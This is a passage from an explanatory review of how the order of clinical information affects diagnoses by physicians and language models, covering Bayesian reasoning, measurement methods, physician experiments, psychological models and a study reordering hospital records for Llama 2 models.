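# How the order of clinical information changes the diagnoses of language models and physicians

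## What an order effect is and how it is measured

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused only by the order in which a person or program receives information. In medicine, the judgment is usually a diagnosis or a probability that the patient has some disease. Two physicians may read the same facts about a patient, one starting with the symptoms and the other with the scan, and reach different diagnoses. Psychologists have found order effects in jurors, people forming impressions of strangers and people estimating probabilities. Medical researchers were testing physicians for them by the mid-1990s. More recently, researchers have run the same kind of test on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

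An order effect can be primacy, where information influences a judgment more when it comes early, or recency, where it does so more when it comes late. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, review experiments on how people learn about causes and find many examples of both, mostly subtle, so neither is a safe default assumption.

### The parts of a case and how a model receives them

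The usual order of clinical information is history, physical examination, laboratory results, then imaging. The history is what the patient tells the clinician about the present complaint, past illnesses, medicines, and family and social circumstances. In the physical examination, the clinician looks at and touches the patient's body. Laboratory tests measure things in samples such as blood, and imaging (X-ray, ultrasound, CT, MRI) shows the inside of the body.

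Doctors work in this sequence because each step guides the next. According to the National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), an accurate history makes the examination more productive and helps clinicians choose tests, and they need some idea of how likely a disease was before a test to interpret its result. StatPearls (2026), a reference work for clinicians, also puts the history first, with the examination tailored to it. Most diagnoses also seem to come from the early steps. *Clinical Skill* cites a study by Peterson and colleagues in which the history led to the final diagnosis in 76% of cases, the examination in 12% and laboratory investigations in 10%. The usual order is a well-founded habit, but not a rule. The National Academies note that clinicians can gather information in different orders, and quote a complaint that many now skip the bedside evaluation and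 go straight to testing.

A language model can receive the whole case in one prompt that ends with a request for a diagnosis. To test for order effects, the experimenter rearranges the case information within the prompt. The case can also arrive over several turns of a conversation, each usually consisting of one new piece of evidence and the model's response. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this format. The model sees ten candidate diagnoses and then one finding per turn. After each finding, it must either answer or wait, and its first answer ends the case. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) also splits cases into turns, asks the diagnostic question either first or last, and moves the laboratory results earlier or later. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the model asks the questions and requests the tests. This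 is closer to clinical practice, but two runs will usually differ in what information the model receives as well as when, so comparing them no longer isolates the effect of order.

A model that can stop at any point may give an early answer, meaning a diagnosis that the findings so far are not enough to support. If one order leads to an early answer and another does not, the two diagnoses rest on different evidence, even though the full list of findings was identical. The difference then reflects when the model answered, and may be little evidence of how it would weigh the complete case.

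### Why order should not matter to an ideal reasoner

Suppose a physician puts the chance of a disease at 67% and then learns of two findings. A finding's likelihood ratio is its probability if the disease is present divided by its probability if the disease is absent. Finding A has a likelihood ratio of 2. Finding B has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, so it is three times as common in patients without the disease as in patients with it. Assume that the findings are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it, so having one doesn't change the probability of having the other in either group.

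Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, is simplest with odds. A probability of 67% is odds of 0.67/0.33, or about 2.03 to 1, and each finding multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$2.03 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \;=\; 2.03 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 \;\approx\; 1.35$$

Odds of 1.35 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 57.5%. A physician should reach that probability in either order, rising to 80% and then falling after hearing A first, or falling to 40% and then rising after hearing B first.

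Real findings are often dependent (fever and a raised white cell count tend to come together), but the result survives. By the chain rule of probability, for a disease D,

$$P(A,B\mid D)=P(A\mid D)\,P(B\mid A,D)=P(B\mid D)\,P(A\mid B,D)$$

and the same holds for patients without D. Take some invented numbers. A appears in 60% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without, B in 50% and 20%, and both together in 40% and 10%. If A comes first, it has a likelihood ratio of 2, and B, among patients who already have A, has a ratio of 2 as well. If B comes first its ratio is 2.5, and A then adds only 1.6. The product is 4 either way. So a finding can properly deserve less weight in second place than in first, and someone who gives it less weight there is not yet making a mistake. What has to agree is the final probability.

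By a Bayesian standard, the same information should lead to the same final probability in any order. If two orders lead to different final probabilities, at least one is wrong, though the comparison alone cannot show which. *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease* (1995) calls order effects contrary to a Bayesian standard in this sense. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, go further and make order independence a requirement for reasoning.

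An exception is when the sequence is itself evidence. A rash that follows a new medicine points to a different cause than a rash that preceded it. Most diseases evolve, as the National Academies point out, and one that affects several organs may begin with signs from only one. The timing of a test can also be informative, because clinicians choose tests based on what they suspect. An early scan for a blood clot in the lungs suggests that somebody already suspected one, whatever the scan found. Giving more weight to recent information can be sensible too. Rottman and Zhang observe that in a changing world, recent events are a better guide to the future than distant ones. For example, yesterday's kidney test is a better guide to the current state of the kidneys than last year's.

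An experimenter has to change the order in which findings are presented without changing the order in which they happened. This works when the description of each finding includes its timing. For example, one case in Feng and colleagues' paper, about a 34-year-old woman with infertility, includes an X-ray from before an earlier operation that showed both fallopian tubes open. That item means the same thing anywhere in the list. Moving a later item that begins with the word "subsequent" would be riskier, because the word refers to whatever comes before it. A physician or model may also treat the first finding listed as the first to happen.

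### The measures

The most direct measure of an order effect is the difference between the probabilities stated under each order. The urinary infection experiment in the next section uses this measure. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996) asked physicians either for one probability at the end of the case or for a new estimate after every piece of information. The stepwise version shows where the estimates under the two orders begin to differ, but repeated asking might itself alter the judgment, and a leading psychological model of the time predicted opposite order effects for the two ways of asking. The sign of the difference shows the direction of the effect. If a finding against the disease lowers the final estimate more when it comes last, the effect is called recency.

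Studies of language models more often score diagnoses as right or wrong. An order effect can then be measured as the range across orders, which is a model's accuracy on one disease under the best order minus its accuracy under the worst. Each order is a permutation of the same items, and the four parts of a case have 24 permutations. Hager and colleagues reordered the information in the records of patients with abdominal pain, and *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) summarises their result as a variation of 5–18% from information order.

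Average accuracy can stay the same even when the order of information changes many diagnoses. For example, a model might diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly under each of two orders, with 60 patients diagnosed correctly under both, ten only under the first, and ten only under the second. The order then determined whether the diagnosis was correct for 20 patients. Another 20 were misdiagnosed under both orders, and some of them may have received a different wrong diagnosis under each.

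The disagreement rate is the share of cases in which two orders of the same findings end in different outcomes. Feng and colleagues count a disagreement when the two runs give different diagnoses, or when one run answers and the other never does; two runs without an answer count as agreement. They average first over the permutations of each case and then over cases, so that a case with many permutations does not dominate the result. The rate has no direction, so it cannot distinguish primacy from recency, or a better order from a worse one.

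It is also blind to any change that leaves the leading diagnosis in place. For that, researchers compare the full set of probabilities over the candidate diagnoses. If P is the distribution under one order, Q the distribution under the other and M their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$JSD(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}+\tfrac12\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

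where y runs over the diagnoses. It is zero when the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, which Feng and colleagues use, its maximum is log 2, about 0.693; with base-2 logarithms the maximum is 1, so figures from different papers may need converting.

If a model gives pneumonia 80% and heart failure 20% under one order, and 60% and 40% under the other, the average is 70% and 30% and the divergence is about 0.024 in natural logarithms. Pneumonia leads under both orders, so the case does not count as a disagreement. If the probabilities are instead 52% and 48% under one order and 48% and 52% under the other, the divergence is only 0.0008, about thirty times smaller, but the leading diagnosis changes. A low divergence with a high disagreement rate can therefore mean that the model was close to a tie or, where the model chooses when to stop, that it acted differently on nearly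 the same probabilities.

Feng and colleagues obtain these probabilities by copying the conversation at a given turn, supplying the beginning of an answer, and reading off the model's probability for each of the ten answer letters. They then rescale the ten numbers to sum to one. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies do not provide for many commercial models.

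All these measures compare judgments at the same point in the evidence or at the end of a run. Scores that accumulate during a run are harder to interpret, because even an ideal reasoner would score higher when the decisive facts come first. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) held sets of facts fixed in 100 cases and changed only their order. Reversing one of the sequences lowered the score from 70.3 to 44.3, but that score tracks the diagnosis as the facts arrive, so some of the 26-point drop would presumably occur even with ideal reasoning.

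### Chance and the repeated-run baseline

A language model usually picks each next piece of text at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore produce different diagnoses. Guan and colleagues open with an example in which GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, was asked whether a son or a daughter was smarter. It chose the son when "my son" was listed first and the daughter when "my daughter" was. They ran each order only once, and a model that ignored order and chose between the two with equal probability would also give different answers half the time.

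If a model gives one diagnosis 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, whatever the order of the information, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A study that ran each order once would therefore report an 18% disagreement rate even though order had no effect.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of variation in two small models. The "order" in the title is a medical order, such as a prescription. They gave the models 50 tasks in a simulated hospital record system and ran every task five times with identical inputs. Among the tasks where the larger, eight-billion-parameter model placed any medical order, two runs differed in what they ordered 78% of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and 33% of the time at 0.05. These rates come from small models and a strict comparison of actions, so they can't be assumed to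 hold for diagnoses by the leading systems.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable continuation, does not reliably make its outputs repeatable. Outputs were identical across runs on the machines that Bellibatlu and colleagues used. But in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), five trials through Amazon's cloud service still varied, even with identical prompts and a temperature of zero. One known cause is that computers round as they add. The rounding depends on how a server groups incoming requests, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks.

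Chance especially inflates the range across orders, because the best and worst results tend to come from the luckiest and unluckiest runs. Suppose a model's accuracy varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the variations are independent and roughly bell-shaped. Two runs will then differ by 2.3 points on average, the best and worst of six by 5.1, and the best and worst of 24 by 7.8. A study that tries more orders will therefore tend to find a larger range even if order has no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues make a similar point about repeated runs. As runs are added, the share of tasks whose results differ at least once cannot fall, whereas the average disagreement between pairs of runs does not automatically grow.

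The remedy is to run the same order several times and use the variation between those runs as the baseline. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how a prompt's wording affects models that grade text, repeats one prompt unchanged and subtracts the agreement between the repeats from the agreement between rewordings. For clinical order, the equivalent is to subtract the disagreement within one order from the disagreement between orders. If diagnoses disagree 30% of the time between orders and 18% within one order, the excess is 12 percentage points. When the effect is reported as a range, the range over six orders should be compared with the range over six repeats of a single order. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that an analysis without repeats can attribute sampling noise to the prompt.

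Repeated runs can show whether order matters, but not whether it matters more than another trivial edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam-style medical cases, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer in 14.1%. In another of their experiments, 14 of 24 comparisons showed an effect beyond sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 effects could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase. Feng and colleagues ran a similar control. They kept the findings and the list of diagnoses in place and only reassigned the letters A to J, which changed the final outcome in 9.7–28.8% of cases, depending on the model.

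## Order effects in physicians' judgments

The clearest example of an order effect in physicians comes from *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1998), which tested whether order matters even in a diagnostic task that physicians know well, diagnosing urinary tract infection. The researchers gave a questionnaire to 400 randomly selected family physicians, and 315 (79%) returned usable answers. The questionnaire described a young woman with acute dysuria (painful urination that began recently).

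The physicians, randomly assigned to two groups, first estimated the probability of infection from the complaint alone. One group then read the history and examination, which supported infection, followed by the laboratory results, which did not. The other group read the laboratory results first. Physicians in both groups gave a new estimate after each piece of information.

The groups began at 67.4% and 67.8%. By the end, the physicians who had read the history and examination first put the probability at 50.9%, and those who had read them last put it at 59.1% (p = 0.03, meaning that if order made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time). Trueblood and Busemeyer (2012), in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning*, give the estimates at each step:

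| Group | Complaint only | After the first set of findings | After both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination first | 67% | 78% | 51% |
| Laboratory results first | 67% | 44% | 59% |

The history and examination raised the physicians' average estimate by 11 points when they came first and by 15 when they came last. The laboratory results lowered it by 23 points when they came first and by 27 when they came last. Both sets of findings changed the estimate more when they came last, which is a recency effect.

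Percentage points are an awkward measure of weight, because rises from 44% to 59% and from 67% to 78% start from different probabilities. Bergus and colleagues therefore also compared the likelihood ratios implied by physicians' estimates before and after a finding. A physician who goes from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 75% (odds of 3 to 1) has treated the finding as if its likelihood ratio were 3. On this measure, too, the physicians who read the history and examination first gave them less weight than those who read them last (p = 0.04).

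It is less clear which findings lost more influence by coming first. Ratios calculated from the group averages in the table are about 1.7 for the history and examination when they came first and 1.8 when they came last, which is almost no difference. For the laboratory results, the ratios are about 0.4 and 0.3, a larger relative difference. These ratios may not match the average of individual physicians' ratios, which a few physicians with very large changes in their estimates can raise considerably. The eight-point gap in the final estimates does not depend on these ratios, but it comes from a single patient and a single pair of orders.

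### Old illnesses and new symptoms

Two earlier experiments changed the position of only one item, the patient's past medical history. In *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease*, one group of family physicians learned the past history first, and the other learned it after the present illness, the examination and the laboratory data. The two groups reached markedly different conclusions about the most likely diagnosis. Physicians who read the past history first considered it much less significant than those who read it last.

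The researchers also wanted to find out where physicians depart from a Bayesian calculation, so they asked for judgments of test accuracy as well as diagnoses at several points in the case. In both groups the main error was in the prior probability, or how likely they thought the disease was before any test. They had less trouble judging how accurate a test was and revising their opinion after the result. This may be connected to the order effect, because a past illness should shape the prior, and physicians seem to have made least use of it when it arrived early enough to do so.

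Chapman and colleagues gave family physicians the case of a patient with a history of lung cancer, a new neurological disturbance that had passed, and a normal CT scan of the head. Lung cancer often spreads to the brain, so the history suggests a brain tumour. The normal scan makes a tumour less likely and a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain, more likely. The physicians judged an ischaemic attack less likely when the cancer history came at the end of the case than when it came at the beginning. This was another recency effect, and it appeared in both more and less experienced physicians.

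The order effect also appeared both in physicians who gave a single estimate at the end and in those who gave one after every item. This matters for interpreting the urinary infection experiment, where everyone gave repeated estimates. *Dwelling on the bad* (Burns, Pothos and White, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people who had to rate a first argument then gave it less weight in their final judgment than people who had only read it. This would add to any recency effect.

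*Constructive biases in clinical judgment* (Wojciechowski, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2021) tested for a pattern seen in earlier work, in which rating one item makes the rating of a contrasting second item more extreme. In the study, 37 clinical psychologists, 36 psychiatrists and 33 psychology students read two-part descriptions of possible eating disorder patients. They always judged the second part but only sometimes the first. The results gave partial evidence of the pattern. The repeated questions may therefore have enlarged the gap in the urinary infection experiment, but Chapman and colleagues' result suggests that they were not the only cause of the recency effect.

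Bergus and Chapman worked on all three of these experiments, which all used written cases and family physicians. The matching results are therefore weaker evidence for recency in general than matching results from three independent experiments would be.

### Experiments that did not find recency

Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents' Diagnostic Accuracy*, expected order to matter but found it made no difference to final accuracy. Fifty-two third-year cardiology residents on a compulsory course in the Netherlands each diagnosed the same 12 chest pain cases, adapted from real emergency department cases that cardiologists had picked for being ambiguous. The researchers randomly assigned 24 residents to see the history first and 28 to see the electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) first. The residents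 gave one diagnosis after the first item and another after seeing both. Two cardiologists, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored each diagnosis as 1, 0.5 or 0.

After one item, the history-first group averaged 0.73 and the ECG-first group 0.49. After both, they averaged 0.75 and 0.74. The gap after one item shows how much more informative the history was than the ECG in these cases. It is not an order effect, because the two groups had seen different evidence by then. A resident who had to stop after one item would have done worse, on average, by starting with the ECG.

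The null result makes a large effect on accuracy unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. Given the spread of the scores, the data are compatible with a true final difference of up to about 0.08 in favour of history first, or about 0.06 in favour of ECG first. The order could also have changed the diagnoses of individual patients without changing the average score. Because the outcome was a score for the diagnosis, the study might not have detected a shift like the one from 59% to 51% in the urinary infection experiment.

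Order did affect how long residents took. They read an ECG in about 64 seconds before seeing the history and 40 seconds after, while the history took just over a minute in either order. Tio and colleagues report that residents improved their diagnoses more when they spent longer on the second item (a correlation of 0.60), and they advise residents to take their time over the history. But the ECG-first group spent longer on its second item, the history, and also had far more room to improve, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between the groups.

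The results of a newer experiment lean slightly towards primacy. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) put a conspicuous but misleading finding at the start of a case, put it at the end, or left it out. In one case, the patient has liver cirrhosis, and the misleading finding is an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier. A student who answers "recurrent prostate cancer" was probably misled by it. The participants were 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates, who each diagnosed 12 different cases, four in each condition.

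The students' average accuracy was 0.27 without the misleading finding, 0.17 with it at the end and 0.11 with it at the start. The finding significantly lowered accuracy in both positions, but the difference between the positions was not significant. Wrong answers that matched the misleading finding made up 0.13 of answers when it was absent, 0.30 when it came last and 0.33 when it came first. Again, the increase was significant for both positions, but the difference between them was not. This is good evidence that misleading findings lead students to wrong diagnoses, but only weak evidence that they do so more often when they come early.

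The effect on reading time was clearer. When the misleading finding came first, students spent about 11% less time per word than they did on the undistorted cases. They showed no significant reduction when it came last. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure, where someone accepts a diagnosis early and pays less attention to the remaining information. They acknowledge that the students may instead have kept reading mainly to confirm their first idea. The instruction to work fast and the accompanying statement that "the first impression is often correct" may also have exaggerated the effect.

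*Primacy Effects in Clinical Judgments of Contingency* (Curley, Young and colleagues, 1988) found definite primacy when medical and nursing trainees saw a series of patients and judged how strongly a finding was related to a disease. The early patients influenced their conclusions too much. This result concerns how the order of patients affects what trainees learn about a finding, so it cannot be compared directly with experiments that rearrange the findings of one patient.

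Curley and colleagues attributed the primacy effect to fading attention. They reasoned that people who stop concentrating misremember how often each combination of finding and disease occurred, and so misjudge the relationship. To test this, the researchers warned medical students that they would have to recall the frequencies, which should keep them attentive to the later patients, and the primacy effect shrank. A vaguer intervention did not significantly help nursing students, though it helped undergraduates somewhat in a non-medical version of the task.

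### How a leading diagnosis distorts new findings

Early information can gain influence through interpretation as well as attention. A physician who already leans towards one diagnosis may read the next finding as more supportive of it than it is, an effect psychologists call information distortion.

*Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues, 2012) measured such distortion in 102 physicians. Each physician read three cases, each with two competing diagnoses: fatigue from diabetes or depression, breathlessness from chronic lung disease or heart failure, and chest pain from the heart or from muscles and joints. Each case opened with information, called the steer, that clearly favoured one diagnosis, followed by several neutral findings. After each finding, the physicians rated which diagnosis it favoured and updated their opinion of the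 case.

To get undistorted ratings for comparison, the researchers had 36 other physicians rate the same findings in random order and outside the cases, so that they had no leading diagnosis to favour. Distortion is the difference between a physician's rating and this control group's average, and it is positive when it favours the physician's leading diagnosis. For example, suppose the control group's average rating for a finding is 0 on a scale from −10 (lung disease) to +10 (heart failure). If a physician who already suspects heart failure rates the finding at +2, the distortion is +2.

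Kostopoulou and colleagues found clear distortion overall (p < 0.001), and physicians distorted more the more strongly they believed in the leading diagnosis. On a 21-point scale, distortion averaged 1.04 units among physicians with over ten years in practice and 1.78 among the others. These amounts are small, but they can accumulate. A physician who reads a neutral finding as mildly supportive becomes more confident in the diagnosis, which then biases how they read the next finding.

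In each physician's third case, findings against the steer followed the neutral ones. Of the physicians who had initially favored the diagnosis the steer suggested, 56% kept it. Those who had distorted information more were more likely to keep it (odds ratio 1.4, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79).

The 56% figure is little evidence of stubbornness, because it is only slightly above the 50% expected if order had no effect. The findings against one dinosis for some physicians were the same findings that favored its rival for others, so by the end all the physicians had seen the same items in different orders. Half had started with evidence for each diagnosis, so without an order effect, equal numbers would have agreed with their first evidence and with their last.

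Two later experiments with the same cases found a recency effect instead. Of their 181 family physicians, 62 ended up favouring the diagnosis they were first steered towards, 98 favoured the one supported by the later evidence, and 21 favoured neither. These physicians also distorted findings to favour the leading diagnosis, so distortion and recency can occur together if strong contrary findings at the end shift physicians' judgments far enough.

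In the later experiments, physicians also rated separately how far each finding supported each diagnosis. They underrated support for the trailing diagnosis by almost one unit on an 11-point scale, but on average they barely overrated support for the leading one. One possible reason is that medical training emphasises ruling diagnoses out. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) explain in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* that the original single scale cannot separate these two distortions. They also suggest that asking about each diagnosis separately may change how physicians evaluate the findings, and they designed a study with fifty family physicians to check this.

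In all these experiments the researchers decided what the physicians would see next, but in *The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis*, Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo (2016) let 148 family physicians choose for themselves. Each physician read a short description of a patient, picked either a common, harmless diagnosis or a rare, serious one, and then clicked on labelled buttons to reveal symptoms, signs and test results. The available findings could not rule out the serious diagnosis, so the right course was to refer the patient to a specialist.

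Physicians' first diagnosis strongly predicted their last (odds ratio 4.78). This relationship disappeared when the researchers adjusted for distortion, which suggests that the first diagnosis influenced the last by changing how physicians interpreted later findings. Physicians who settled on the harmless diagnosis had looked at no fewer findings than the others, but 70% of them did not refer the patient, compared with 3% of those who settled on the serious one. However, the physicians chose their own first diagnosis. Those who started with the harmless one may have known less about the serious disease, which could have affected both how they interpreted the findings and their final diagnosis.

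### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) is a psychological theory of when people show recency and when they show primacy. A person starts with a belief S between 0 and 1 that some hypothesis is true, and then adjusts it for each new item of evidence. Each item has a strength s, between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly for). For judging whether a hypothesis is true, the rule is

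$$S_k=\begin{cases}S_{k-1}+\beta\,(1-S_{k-1})\,s_k & \text{if } s_k>0\\[4pt] S_{k-1}+\alpha\,S_{k-1}\,s_k & \text{if } s_k<0\end{cases}$$

where β is the person's sensitivity to supporting evidence and α the sensitivity to opposing evidence. A supporting item closes some fraction of the distance from the current belief up to 1. An opposing item removes some fraction of the current belief.

For example, suppose a physician starts with a belief of 0.67 and receives one finding of strength +0.5 and one of −0.5, with both sensitivities equal to 1. If the supporting finding comes first, the belief rises by half of the remaining 0.33, to 0.835, and the opposing finding then halves it to about 0.42. If the opposing finding comes first, the belief falls to 0.335, and the supporting finding then raises it by half of the remaining 0.665, to about 0.67. The same evidence therefore produces final beliefs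 25 percentage points apart, depending on its order.

These order effects arise from a contrast effect. According to *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993), the stronger the current belief, the more negative information lowers it and the less positive information raises it. Bayes' rule does not work this way. For example, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 lowers a Bayesian probability of 99% only to about 97%. In the belief-adjustment model, an item of evidence with strength −0.5 lowers a belief of 0.99 to about 0.50.

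Some algebra makes the prediction more exact. Call the fraction of the distance that the supporting item closes p, and the fraction of the belief that the opposing item removes n. The final beliefs under the two orders then differ by

$$\big[S(1-n)+\big(1-S(1-n)\big)p\big]-\big[S+(1-S)p\big](1-n)=pn$$

So the size of the order effect does not depend on the starting belief S. It grows as the conflicting items get stronger, and disappears if either item has no effect. In the example it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When two items both support the hypothesis, the belief's distance from 1 shrinks by the same two fractions in either order, so there is no order effect. Ibrahim and Shehata list the same predictions of strong recency for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence.

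*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model directly. Participants showed a recency effect when the evidence conflicted, and the effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as predicted. It persisted after training meant to help them.

The urinary infection data allow a rough check of the rule in physicians. When presented first, the history and examination raised the average estimate from 0.67 to 0.78, a third of the distance to 1. When the laboratory results came first, they lowered it from 0.67 to 0.44, or by about 34%. With those two fractions, the rule predicts final estimates of 0.51 with the history and examination first and 0.63 with them last. The physicians' actual averages were 0.51 and 0.59. The rule therefore predicts the direction of the order effect correctly and one of the two final estimates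 almost exactly, but it predicts a gap of about 11 percentage points when the actual gap was eight.

The model predicts primacy when people give a single judgment after a short and simple series of items. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to anchor on the first item and adjust for the rest only as a group, which gives early information more weight. They also expected primacy to grow in long series, as people tire and become less sensitive to each new item, much like the fading attention that Curley and colleagues proposed.

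In Chapman and colleagues' lung cancer experiment, physicians who gave only one estimate, at the end, showed recency rather than the primacy that the first of these predictions implies. The model could still explain this result, because Hogarth and Einhorn thought that people update item by item when the material is complex, even if nobody asks them to, which produces recency. A clinical case may well be complex in this sense. But unless a researcher classifies a case as simple or complex before seeing the results, the model can explain either primacy or recency.

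The rule also does not obviously explain information distortion. It gives each item of information a fixed strength, and the current belief affects only how far the item shifts that belief. In Kostopoulou and colleagues' experiments, the leading diagnosis changed how physicians rated the item itself. A neutral finding should have a strength of zero and leave the belief unchanged, but physicians who already favoured a diagnosis did not treat it as neutral.

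### The quantum probability account

Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer proposed a different explanation in 2011 and fitted it to the urinary infection data. Their model uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics, which, unlike those of ordinary probability, allow the order of two questions to affect the answer. They use the mathematics to describe judgments, without claiming that the brain works by quantum physics.

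In ordinary probability theory, a physician could assign a probability to every combination of examination findings, laboratory results and diagnosis. Trueblood and Busemeyer assume that people often can't do this. In their model, a physician considers the history and examination from one point of view and the laboratory results from another, and has no single view that covers both. They call such pieces of information incompatible. Moving to the second point of view disturbs the conclusions reached from the first, so the physician's judgment depends on the order in which the information is considered.

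The mathematics represents a state of belief as an arrow of length 1, and each possible answer to a question as a line, plane or larger subspace. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection, or shadow, on that answer's subspace. When the person accepts a piece of evidence, the arrow is projected onto the subspace for that evidence and rescaled to length 1. The next piece of evidence then acts on this new arrow.

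An invented example in two dimensions shows how this produces an order effect. Suppose the answer "infection" is a horizontal line, the line for the examination findings lies 30 degrees from it, and the line for the laboratory results lies 60 degrees from it in the same direction. If a physician considers the laboratory results and then the examination, the arrow ends on the examination line, and the probability of infection is cos² 30° = 75%. In the opposite order, the arrow ends on the laboratory line, and the probability is cos² 60° = 25%. Only the last item affects the probability, which is the most extreme form of recency. In a space with more dimensions, the subspace for a piece of evidence can be a plane or something larger. The arrow's position within that subspace still depends on where it was before, so earlier evidence also affects the probability.

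The quantum account has done well in comparisons with its main rival, the belief-adjustment model. The urinary infection data consist of only six averages, so fitting them is an easy test. Trueblood and Busemeyer had a richer data set from a mock jury experiment in which 291 people judged guilt after hearing a prosecution and a defence. Each side's case could be weak or strong, and either side could go first, giving eight conditions. The quantum model fitted these data better than two versions of the belief-adjustment model with the same number of adjustable parameters. One belief-adjustment version also fitted well, and only a further experiment with extreme evidence distinguished it from the quantum model. The account later predicted a new order effect in judgments of how likely an effect is given two causes, which Trueblood and Busemeyer confirmed in an experiment.

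A common objection is that the quantum framework is too flexible. Wojciechowski and colleagues, who use quantum models themselves, concede that both quantum and Bayesian theories are difficult to disprove, and that researchers can stretch any framework this general to cover any result. They want to judge whether a particular model's assumptions are reasonable. In the medical case, the key assumption is that physicians can't think about examination findings and laboratory results together. This is a strong assumption, because part of physicians' training is learning which combinations of symptoms and test results go with which disease. A good fit to the final estimates doesn't establish the assumption, since the belief-adjustment model produces a similar pattern without it.

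Burns and colleagues reanalysed three published studies, ran two new experiments, and found that negative items affected people's responses to later positive items more than positive items affected responses to later negative ones. They know of no quantum model that predicts this asymmetry. The belief-adjustment model can produce it only if the negative items are further from the person's initial opinion than the positive ones. None of the tasks involved diagnosis (in one, participants weighed arguments for and against a change in behaviour), so it is unclear whether physicians show the same asymmetry.

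The account could also be tested by looking at the effect of experience. In *A Quantum Framework for Probabilistic Inference*, ordinary probability described people's judgments better as they became more familiar with a task. If this carried over to medicine, order effects should fade in cases that physicians see often. But Bergus and colleagues chose painful urination because it is familiar to family doctors, and they still found an eight-point gap. Chapman and colleagues found recency in both more and less experienced physicians. However, getting used to a laboratory task over an hour or so may be quite different from spending years in medical practice.

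## Rearranging real hospital records

In 2024, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues rearranged the information in 2,400 real hospital cases and gave the cases to three language models (*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*). They tried every order of three of the four parts of a case. For one model and one disease, accuracy was 18 percentage points higher under the best order than under the worst. The models were all versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and which nobody would now choose for diagnosis, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer models.

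### Building the cases

The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of almost 300,000 patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, with identifying details removed. Hager and colleagues looked for people who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain and turned out to have appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). They searched the diagnosis codes first, then checked each discharge summary by hand and kept a patient only if one of the four diseases was the first diagnosis listed. They excluded anyone who had more than one of the four.

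Hospital records usually state the diagnosis, so the researchers put much of their work into removing it. They excluded patients whose history already named the disease, most of whom had arrived from another hospital already diagnosed. They kept only the "findings" part of each radiology report, because the radiologist's conclusions often state the diagnosis, and blanked out any remaining mention of it. When a laboratory test was repeated, they used the first result.

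The resulting dataset, MIMIC-CDM (for "clinical decision making"), has two versions. In one, the model starts with the history and has to request everything else. In the other, which the order experiment used, a single prompt contains the history, the physical examination, the laboratory results that clinical guidelines call for, and every report of abdominal imaging. The models therefore received the same evidence in every order, and none could answer before receiving all of it.

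### Six orders and three models

Hager and colleagues always put the history first and rearranged the other three parts, which gives six orders. The experiment therefore can't show whether the position of the history matters. Two of the physician experiments did vary that position.

The three models were Llama 2 Chat, made by Meta, and two versions of Llama 2 that others had trained further, OASST and WizardLM. Each had 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At the time, the rules for MIMIC data did not allow researchers to send it to outside companies, which ruled out models such as GPT-4.

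The table gives the range across orders, in percentage points, for each model and disease.

| Disease | Patients | Llama 2 Chat | OASST | WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 957 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Cholecystitis | 648 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Diverticulitis | 257 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
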